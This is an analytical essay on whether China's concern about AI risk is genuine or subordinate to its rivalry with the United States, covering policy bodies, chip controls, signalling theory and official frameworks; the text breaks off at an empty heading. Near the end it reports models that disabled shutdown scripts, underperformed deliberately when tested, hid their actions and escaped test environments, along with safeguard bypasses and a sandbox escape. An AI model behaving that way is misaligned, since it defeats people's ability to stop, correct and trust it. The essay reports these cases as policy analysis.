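# Is China's concern about AI risk genuine, or secondary to its rivalry with the United States?

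## The dispute, the rivalry and who makes AI policy in China

China and the United States build the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their governments compete over the technology, and both say they worry about where it could lead. In September 2026, China's position looked inconsistent. On 14 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering" in response to American AI executives who wanted to slow the technology down, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Ten days later, Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

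The two statements clash less than they seem to. The main call for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic. His essay also urged Washington to keep the most advanced chips out of China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A government could fear AI and still refuse a slowdown that came with chip restrictions. Talking about human control on a state visit can also be diplomatically useful, even for a government with no great fear of AI. The statements alone therefore don't settle whether China's government fears AI.

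### Four answers

Some analysts think the concern is sincere. In an August 2025 op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a precondition for moving fast. Tse founded Concordia AI, a Chinese firm that researches AI safety. His evidence is mostly government action: Xi chaired a Politburo study session that April and warned of "unprecedented" risks, the national emergency plan now lists AI safety next to pandemics and cyberattacks, and regulators had pulled more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that fears human extinction from AI, collects Chinese statements from 2023 to 2026 that also suggest concern about AI risk. These are nearly all statements rather than actions, so they are limited evidence of what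 Chinese leaders would give up for safety.

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, takes the opposite view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that safety talk is a tool of competition. He grants that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, but he thinks the fear of falling further behind drives Beijing's priorities and that Beijing wants safety talks mainly as a route to American technology. His strongest evidence is the only formal AI dialogue the two governments held under Biden, in 2024. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts who set out shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

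That evidence is a little weaker than it sounds. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, lists the Chinese delegation in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* It included officials from the science ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator as well as diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames both governments for staffing the channel with generalists. The makeup of the delegation therefore shows little about Chinese motives, but McGuire's account of what the Chinese side complained about still stands.

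A third group holds that the concern is real but ranks below other goals. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in late 2025, credits Chinese institutions with some serious work on the risks of frontier models but concludes that this is "a secondary priority" behind AI development and economic growth. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, is harsher: "expect China first, not safety first". Colville also leans somewhat towards McGuire's view. When the internet regulator issued a catalogue of AI risks in 2025, an official commentary said it would "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. That is a sales argument, though it doesn't prove that the drafters had no other reason.

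Another view is that Chinese officials are worried about different risks. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that they think first of political and social trouble, such as faked videos of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, or unrest that could threaten the Party. Chan sees cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct, correct or stop, as newer and growing worries. This view weakens some of Tse's evidence without disputing the facts. China does make companies test public AI models before release, but on Chan's account those tests exist mostly to catch political and social harms. They show that the state takes some AI risks seriously, and the dispute is then about which ones.

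Translation makes this harder. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" from accidents and "security" against enemies or unrest, so English translators have to choose between the two or use both. The regulator uses the word in "content security", its term for keeping politically unwelcome output off the internet, and in the name of its risk catalogue, where it is translated as "safety". Sheehan translates the name of one official working group as "AI Safety/Security". English readers who learn that China has put "AI safety" into its emergency plan may think of runaway AI, when the drafters may have meant hacking, or both. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that Western and Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, even where the vocabulary looks the same.

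The four answers overlap more than their advocates usually admit. Someone could accept Chan's list of dangers, agree with *AI Frontiers* that growth usually comes first, and still think McGuire is right about what Chinese diplomats want from a meeting with Americans.

### Chips, the capability gap and distillation

The rivalry matters to all of these readings because it gives each country a reason to distrust what the other says about the dangers of AI.

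Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips needed to train and run large AI models, and of the equipment for making such chips. In May 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described American policy as moving towards "selective, conditional approval" of sales. They read this as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a steady supply of computing power. McGuire, who wants the controls much tighter, says Chinese firms can still buy some American chips legally, rent others through cloud services, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American tools. Even so, he expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms.

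Shortly before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire put China eight months behind the United States. He also says that the capability of leading models doubles every four months, so the gap would be two doublings, or a factor of four. He doesn't explain how he measured it. Chan calls the best models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot "nearly as powerful" as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. KPBS reports that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable, and often cheaper to use. These claims can all be roughly true, since a model may match its rivals at everyday work and trail them on the hardest tasks. China is probably behind by months rather than years.

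Chinese companies have also competed by giving away much of their work as open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, Una Hajdari (2026) describes China as betting on such models and showing no sign of wanting to slow down. The strategy wins users abroad. It also affects safety, because a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, whatever it later learns about the model.

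The sharpest quarrel of 2026 is over distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the full cost of developing them. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, KPBS reports. The ministry has a point about the technique, since labs routinely distill their own models, but the American complaint is about distilling someone else's.

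All this affects how each government interprets what the other says. In the KPBS report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system being assessed, but as the Asia Society analysis points out, that can easily sound in Washington like a request for the technology itself. The name of the subject has also become political. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", a term researchers normally keep for AI beyond human ability. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, China agreed to use the term too.

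According to Chan, Chinese companies are short of computing power, so they think AI that could rapidly improve itself is still a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. If they do, the US chip controls may have made Chinese officials less afraid of this danger by making it seem remote.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects each government to reduce AI risks because its own national security requires it, whatever the other does. On that view, Beijing could want to beat the United States and still be genuinely frightened of its own models. But Sheehan would see bad faith if Chinese officials offered safety only in exchange for looser chip controls, and says the Americans should walk away in that case.

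### Who decides

Several bodies with different jobs share AI policy in China, all of them under the Party, so phrases like "China thinks" or "Beijing wants" oversimplify. Xi leads the Party, and under him are the Politburo, a group of roughly two dozen senior officials, and its much smaller Standing Committee. In Sheehan's map of the system, the Party holds real political power and controls state bodies either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside them. Top leaders set the direction and approve the results, while the ministries and agencies below them write almost all of the regulations. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans, including the AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Sheehan warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars within this system, and he calls parts of his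 map informed speculation.

| Body | What it does on AI | Who matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most of the binding rules | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Gathers foreign intelligence; helps test for cyber weaknesses | Chen Yixin, the minister |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy among ministries | Vice premiers Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |
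| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry; co-signs CAC rules | Vice premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises leaders on science; funds research | Ding Xuexiang |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Drafts technical standards and the official list of AI risks | Works under the CAC |

The CAC is the key agency on control. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and Cai Qi now chairs, which gives it close access to the top leadership. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to the Asia Society analysis. That background shows in the agency's work, which for most of the past five years, Sheehan writes, concentrated on the political risks of what AI systems might generate or spread. It started to address psychological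 harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) only in the last two years or so. The Ministry of State Security approaches AI as a matter of espionage and hacking. In September 2026 its minister warned in a public essay that American models could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure.

The growth side took its present shape because China's leaders feared falling behind the United States. In the years after the 2017 plan, the science ministry led on AI and the CAC had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, by Sheehan's account, the size of the American lead alarmed China's leaders, who had just spent two years cracking down on their own technology companies. They reconsidered the balance between control and development, and apparently told the NDRC, the country's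 main economic planner, to coordinate AI policy across the government. They never announced this, and outsiders don't seem to know exactly how it works. But since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key AI regulations, and it now runs the AI+ plan. Sheehan has also heard that the NDRC oversees the country's most visible safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

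The roles of China's AI policymakers overlap, so they don't divide neatly into one camp worried about risk and another focused on development. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued policy on AI agents, which Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes as the usual pairing of faster development with stronger security. The industry ministry both promotes AI in factories and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. The science ministry has had less to do with regulation since a reorganisation in 2023. It now serves as the office of a Party commission on science and technology under Ding Xuexiang, and its main influence is probably on what top leaders hear about AI's long-term direction.

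TC260 may be the most important of these bodies for frontier risks. It writes technical standards, which spell out what general rules require of companies and testers. With a government cybersecurity centre, it also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the catalogue of dangers and countermeasures that Colville found so commercially minded. The framework is not binding, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC, which had grown slower to issue new binding rules, keeps its influence through the committee's yearly updates. Sheehan reports that the framework's list of risks now serves as the plan for new batches of standards, and expects a recently formed TC260 working group to become central to how the state deals with frontier models.

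According to the Asia Society analysis, as of mid-2026 no Chinese body had both the expertise to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous and the authority to act across the whole government. The analysis reaches much the same conclusion about the United States. The foreign ministry, which rejected the slowdown calls, relies on outside experts for technical advice and cannot direct the CAC, the NDRC or the security services. Xi can direct all of them. His words at the White House are therefore a better guide to policy than a spokesperson's reply at a press briefing, but an agency still has to turn "human control" into requirements for companies.

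## What it means for a government's concern to be genuine or secondary

People who ask whether China's concern about AI is genuine may want to know whether the officials who make decisions think AI is dangerous, how much those officials would give up to reduce the danger, or what else they gain by talking about it. Analysts often answer different questions and then assume they disagree. For example, Tse, McGuire and a commentary in *AI Frontiers* could all be right. Tse's list of government actions is mainly evidence that officials think AI is dangerous. The *AI Frontiers* commentary, which called safety "a secondary priority", is about how much they would give up to reduce the danger. McGuire's charge that Beijing treats safety talks as a route to American technology is about what else they gain.

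### Belief, rank and use

A concern can be both sincere and useful. A drug company can believe that its vaccine saves lives and also want to sell it. Chinese officials can likewise believe that the dangers in their catalogue of AI risks are real and also hope that the catalogue will "gain international trust". Almost any government can find a use for its concerns, so a concern is instrumental only when officials voice it mainly to gain something else, such as influence or relief from export controls.

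How high a priority a government gives a risk depends partly on how near the danger seems. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers think rapidly self-improving AI is a long way off, they could give it low priority without being indifferent to it. They might raise its priority quickly if they came to think it was closer.

A government can fear AI risk and still be bad at reducing it, so weak safeguards are evidence of insincerity only if officials knew about them, could have fixed them and chose not to. Sceptics sometimes cite such weaknesses as a reason to doubt official rhetoric. China Media Project, for example, asks why a country so fixated on AI regulation trails on something so basic. It reports getting past a Chinese model's safeguards in five minutes, while British government testers needed up to seven hours for some of the models they tried.

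### Secondary to the rivalry, caused by it or used in it

China's concern about AI risk is secondary to its rivalry with the United States if officials choose competition whenever the two conflict. The rivalry causes the concern if officials would have much less of it, or none, without the rival. Officials use the concern in the rivalry when they invoke the danger to gain an advantage.

A government might fear AI cyberattacks only because its rival can launch them. That fear would come from the rivalry, but it would still be sincere. It might also be near the top of the government's agenda, so it need not be secondary. Whether officials exploit the fear is a separate question. They could quietly repair their power grid's software, or they could publicise the threat to make the rival look reckless. The Chinese state security minister's warning about American models and China's infrastructure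 seems to reflect this kind of fear, at least in part.

Such a fear differs in the policy it supports. The imaginary government would want better cyber defences, and perhaps attack tools of its own. It might accept a mutual ban on attacking hospitals or power stations. But it would have no particular reason to slow the development of its own models or to worry about loss of control.

Concern about AI risk could speed up the race. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described a "security dilemma" in which any state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence, and eases when states can easily tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An AI system that finds flaws in software is hard to classify because the same list of flaws helps both the people repairing the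 software and the people breaking into it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations have studied for decades how governments can learn each other's intentions when all have reasons to lie. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can send "on the cheap", from indices, behaviour too costly or too much a part of the government's make-up to fake. According to Snyder, scholars now usually call these cheap talk and costly signals. The newer terms don't match Jervis's exactly, because an index need not be a message. For example, what a security service buys for its own protection may reveal more than anything it publishes.

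*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) describes the standard argument against relying on cheap talk, which is that a government can take an action that requires no sacrifice whether its intentions are good or bad, so the action does not help anyone tell which they are.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a leader can make a signal more credible. The leader can tie hands, by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish the leader for breaking it, or sink costs, by paying up front for something like a troop mobilisation. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later, and that the other two combinations also exist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four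 to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only for breaking the commitment | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens next | Licensing and registration rules; large test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
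| Reducible costs | Now, but the sender can recover them by following through | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Promises about AI safety probably constrain Chinese leaders only weakly. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), doubt that domestic audiences punish leaders for empty threats as often as audience-cost theory implies. Promises of restraint seem to constrain leaders even less. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival, and cites experiments in which the penalty for breaking an assurance was small or absent. Chinese leaders also face no competitive elections, although Quek cites research suggesting that audience costs exist in authoritarian states too.

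The size of the cost also matters. Quek told 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory, and varied the threat's cost to that country from 0 to 10. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, people found a threat with a cost of 2 no more credible than one with no cost, but found a threat with a cost of 10 clearly more credible. Only reducible costs added credibility at the low level. The experiment measured what persuades people, not which threats are honest, but it suggests that a slightly burdensome AI rule will not persuade many Americans.

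Yoder points out that a signal is credible because sending it would harm a dishonest sender's interests, whether or not it harms an honest sender's. A Chinese AI rule is therefore a credible sign of concern only if a government that did not fear AI would have been unwilling to impose it.

Talk can still be informative. Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), argues that this is true even of private threats unaccompanied by action, because a threat may damage the wider relationship, which gives a government that cares little about the issue a reason not to bluff. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested this kind of claim on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. They found that Soviet actions changed White House beliefs more than Soviet words did, and that private statements changed them more than public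 ones. They argue that public statements are noisier because governments address several audiences at once. They studied threats, so the finding may not fully apply to expressions of worry. If it does, what Chinese officials tell Americans in private deserves more weight than speeches, though outsiders rarely learn what was said.

### Four tests for China

One test is to compare what officials say at home with what they say abroad. Lyhne-Gold explains in *External Propaganda* that the Communist Party has long followed a principle of "distinction between inside and outside" (内外有别), tailoring its propaganda separately for foreign and Chinese audiences. If officials warned foreigners about losing control of AI but never mentioned it to their own ministries, the warnings would look like diplomacy. Warnings that appear in domestic instructions are harder to explain that way.

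Comparing what China's government says at home with what it says abroad is less reliable than it used to be. Lyhne-Gold describes how the internet has eroded the boundary between the two, and Chinese officials presumably know that foreign analysts translate their domestic documents. According to *Changing Strategies and Mixed Agendas*, China's propaganda officials have also used messages for foreigners to feed nationalism at home. Dull administrative documents, such as budgets and training materials, are therefore probably better evidence than domestic speeches.

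Another test is whether a government's rules cost its own firms money. A rule that delays or bans a profitable product is evidence that officials take some danger seriously. Rules that only require what companies already do are not evidence of this. Nor are rules that fall mostly on foreign competitors, since a government with no fear of AI might want them for commercial reasons.

The best evidence of how a government ranks its goals is what it does when they conflict. When the same policy serves both safety and growth, almost any ranking fits the facts. Leaders have to choose when, for instance, a Chinese company's best model needs more testing and an American competitor has just released a better one.

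A government can fail this test and still believe the risk is real. Yoder observes that the usual ways of reassuring other states, such as cutting military forces, leave even a well-meaning state more exposed to its enemies. A Chinese government that was terrified of AI might refuse to slow down alone because it feared American dominance more. It might also leave expensive safety work to others. Yoder compares China's reluctance to pay for global public goods with that of the United States in the late nineteenth century, which kept its own tariffs high while Britain maintained an open world economy. The British could not tell whether the Americans opposed the open economy or were only letting someone else pay for it.

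The last test is whether the concern persists when the diplomatic gain disappears. If Chinese officials talk about AI safety mainly to get chips, they should lose interest once Washington sells them the chips or makes clear that it never will. Persistence matters especially for a rising power. Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims has strong reasons to cooperate while it is weak, since cooperation keeps stronger states from trying to stop its rise. American observers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when China's cooperative behaviour was consistent with both a friendly government and an unfriendly one that was willing to wait.

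But a genuine concern can still fade. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the standard models give each state a fixed "type", a set of hidden motives, whereas real motives shift as officials come and go and as a state's power grows. They are writing about whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to destroy its rivals, so Chinese officials have much the same difficulty judging Americans. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that scientists should build technical checks that make deception harder and more costly, without waiting for political trust.

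### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates about China.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a government's concern is sincere and a 50 percent chance that it is instrumental. The government's leader then gives a speech about the dangers of AI. The observer thinks a sincere government would give such a speech with probability 0.9 and an instrumental one with probability 0.8. The new probability of sincerity is

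(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 percent.

The speech barely matters, because both kinds of government would probably have given it. Now suppose that the government instead issues a rule that costs its own companies a lot of money, which a sincere government would do with probability 0.5 and an instrumental one with probability 0.1. Starting again from 50 percent, the result is

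(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83 percent.

The rule is much stronger evidence of sincerity than the speech because a sincere government is 5 times as likely as an insincere one to issue the rule, but only 1.125 times as likely to give the speech. This is true even though a sincere government is less likely to issue the rule than to give the speech.

By the same numbers, a missing rule is evidence against sincerity, but far from proof. A sincere government would fail to issue the rule half the time and an instrumental one nine times in ten, so the rule's absence lowers the probability of sincerity from 50 to about 36 percent.

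Collecting quotations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. MIRI dates China's openness to international cooperation on AI to 2017 or earlier, mostly on the basis of public statements. Ten speeches, treated as independent pieces of evidence, would raise the probability in this example from 50 to about 76 percent. But officials repeat approved phrases, so the tenth speech adds much less evidence than the first.

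### Whose concern, and about what?

The calculation wrongly treats a government as one person with one set of beliefs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the safety network CnAISDA to worries among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Well-connected people then promoted the idea, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They may be sincere. The officials who let them set up the network may have agreed with them, or may have wanted a Chinese body to send to international meetings.

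It is hard to say how a government ranks its concerns for the same reason. When several ministries have to agree on a rule, the final text shows what they could all accept, which may not match anyone's priorities. Sincerity is still a meaningful question, but it has to be asked about particular people and decisions. Xi's beliefs matter most to whether China would sign a treaty on AI, while the beliefs of officials at the CAC may matter more to what a company must test before releasing a model.

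The objection about censorship is harder to answer because Chinese regulators have an obvious reason to control AI that has nothing to do with accidents or loss of control. China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes the Party's information control as embedded in Chinese models. A strict rule made in the name of *anquan* (safety or security) may therefore be costly and sincere without being about accidents or loss of control.

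Yoder argues that, in general, one action can serve several goals, so outsiders often can't tell which ones motivated it. China's push for control of the South China Sea, for example, could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares far more about some of these goals than others.

In the example above, the costly rule was strong evidence only because a government with no real fear of AI accidents would rarely issue it. Suppose that half of such governments are keen to censor and would issue the rule with probability 0.5, while the rest would issue it with probability 0.1. The average is then 0.3, and the rule raises the probability of sincerity to about 63 percent instead of 83. If all of them were keen to censor, the rule would be no evidence of a fear of accidents.

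Censorship can't explain everything, though, and outsiders can be too quick to attribute a government's actions to domestic politics. Yarhi-Milo expects hawkish officials to dismiss even costly gestures from an adversary as the product of its domestic politics or economic interests. Soviet leaders made this mistake in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Nixon's administration put American forces on high alert worldwide to show resolve, but Katagiri and Min recount that many Soviet leaders concluded the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

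Readers can limit both errors by looking at what a rule makes companies test. A censor has good reason to test whether a chatbot will criticise the Party, but much less reason to test whether it can resist being switched off or help someone make a pathogen.

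## Which dangers Chinese leaders and officials describe

The fullest official Chinese account of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes each September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In 2024 the Framework said that AI escaping human control could not be ruled out. By 2026 it described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts, and Xi Jinping began to use some of the same language that year. But the day before the latest edition came out, the minister of state security published an essay with a mostly different list of dangers, nearly all of which involved hostile foreigners.

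### Loss of control in the three frameworks

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework left open the possibility that future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The framework also had a diplomatic purpose. The introduction to its English text presents it as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers.

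In version 2.0, a year later, the drafters added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. Regulators who plan to tighten the rules gradually as models improve would have no time to do so if such a leap occurred. The drafters also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website tied this principle to threats to human survival and mentioned a scenario of AI "breaking loose".

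Version 2.0 also proposed practical measures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI that lists loss of control first. The appendix calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also used "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which could happen without an AI system disobeying anyone. They worried that terrorists could get such knowledge from an AI system, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data.

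TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. The wording is mild for such a serious concern, but the framework no longer describes this acceleration as something in the future.

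The same change appears in a boxed passage on "unexpected autonomous behaviour". Citing industry reports, the drafters describe models that kept working after a shutdown command by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust.

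The best-known escapes of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so this passage may draw more on foreign companies' disclosures than on Chinese testing. Repeating such findings is also easy. But the passage does show that its drafters understand the technical problem, which a reader of version 1.0 could reasonably have doubted.

### Inherent, application and secondary risks

The drafters of version 3.0 sort dangers by where they come from.

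- **Inherent risks** are flaws in the technology itself, meaning the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. A model may invent facts, for example, or someone may have poisoned its training data.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI, whether carelessly or with bad intent. Examples include an agent with more access than it needs, a robot that misjudges its surroundings and injures someone, or a criminal who uses AI to break into a network.
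- **Secondary risks** are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics.

Loss of control appears under more than one heading. The inherent risks include models that take permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. The drafters mention the possibility that AI could escape human control altogether when they introduce the secondary risks. Under application risks, they describe an agent with a legitimate task that decides by itself to attack another system to finish it. Developers can test for a model that deceives its evaluators, but it is much less clear what a company could do about a general loss of human control over AI, which may be why the drafters treat it as a social consequence.

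The categories have grown with the technology. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the changes in a state television interview, which the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said version 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks, and version 2.0 put more emphasis on knock-on effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. Version 3.0 gives agents and robots their own headings because what an agent does online can now have consequences in the physical world.

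In these documents, *anquan* covers both safety and security. The list of inherent risks includes software flaws and back doors and, a few lines later, "individual countries" that use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services, an obvious reference to the United States. China therefore counts the rivalry itself among the risks of AI. But this is one entry among dozens, and it gives no reason to think the others were invented.

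The drafters also say that promoting innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务). In the same sentence they call preventing risk the starting point and end goal of governance, so an official could quote it to support almost any decision. They promise quick action against risks to national security and human survival, and research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Sheehan and Singer wrote of version 2.0 that China gave development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice, and the new wording does not reverse that order.

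When the state television interviewer asked why companies would follow a document that isn't binding, Wen replied that regulators can measure companies against it, and that companies that follow it will earn their customers' trust. The frameworks tend to lead to work on technical standards. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 published a draft plan of technical standards four months after version 1.0, and it began recruiting organisations to write a formal standard on grading AI risks ten days after version 2.0. But the Chinese government gives up almost nothing by publishing a non-binding list of dangers, so the list is better evidence of what the experts around the CAC know than of what the leadership would give up.

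### What Xi and the Party leadership have said

Statements from the top are shorter and vaguer.

| Date | Occasion | Main audience | Wording on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee | Party and state officials | Calls for a system to oversee AI safety |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Senior officials, with a public summary | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
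| January 2026 | Politburo study session on future technologies | Senior officials, with a public summary | Loss of control, as a danger of new technologies in general |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | The Chinese public and foreign guests | Loss of control of AI, which must "always remain under human control" |

The Third Plenum decision was a long programme of reforms that said very little about AI, but its call for AI oversight came in a section on public security and public safety. An expert told China Media Project that no document at this level had previously referred directly to AI safety in that sense, as opposed to the safety of online content. Sheehan wrote that summer in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological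 progress.

Specialists writing in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, disagreed about the April 2025 Politburo session. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said Xi's phrase "unprecedented risks" was his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then, and noted that Xi had also asked for technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The official summary didn't mention large language models, agents or AI beyond human ability, and the professor who briefed the Politburo was a computer vision researcher from an older school of AI research.

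Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation, took a position between them. They noted that the summary had a whole paragraph on safety, while such documents usually have only a sentence or two. But Xi described no concrete dangers, and they thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the risks of frontier models. Their caution seems right, since the unprecedented risks Xi warned of could be rogue AI, mass unemployment or American chip controls.

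Xi was more specific in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech that Xi had already raised loss of control in January, when the Politburo discussed future technologies in general. His public speech in Shanghai in July was the first time he is known to have applied the phrase to AI in particular.

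Arcesati is still unsure whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks is one sign that they might, since an inherent risk can be a flaw in how a model works. But she cites an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, which leaned towards a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power in a world full of intelligent machines.

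Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses on why the language changed. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it as a formality. In July Xi gave it a prominent place in his remarks in Shanghai, a few days after discussing it at some length at a national science conference. Lu thinks Beijing saw the safety of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which companies build products) as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she argues, China needs to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

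Arcesati's account of what Xi fears is compatible with Lu's account of what Xi gains by voicing those fears. The timing that Lu describes has a second explanation, since a country has more to worry about when its own models can break out of a test. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 during the conference at which Xi spoke.

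### At home and abroad

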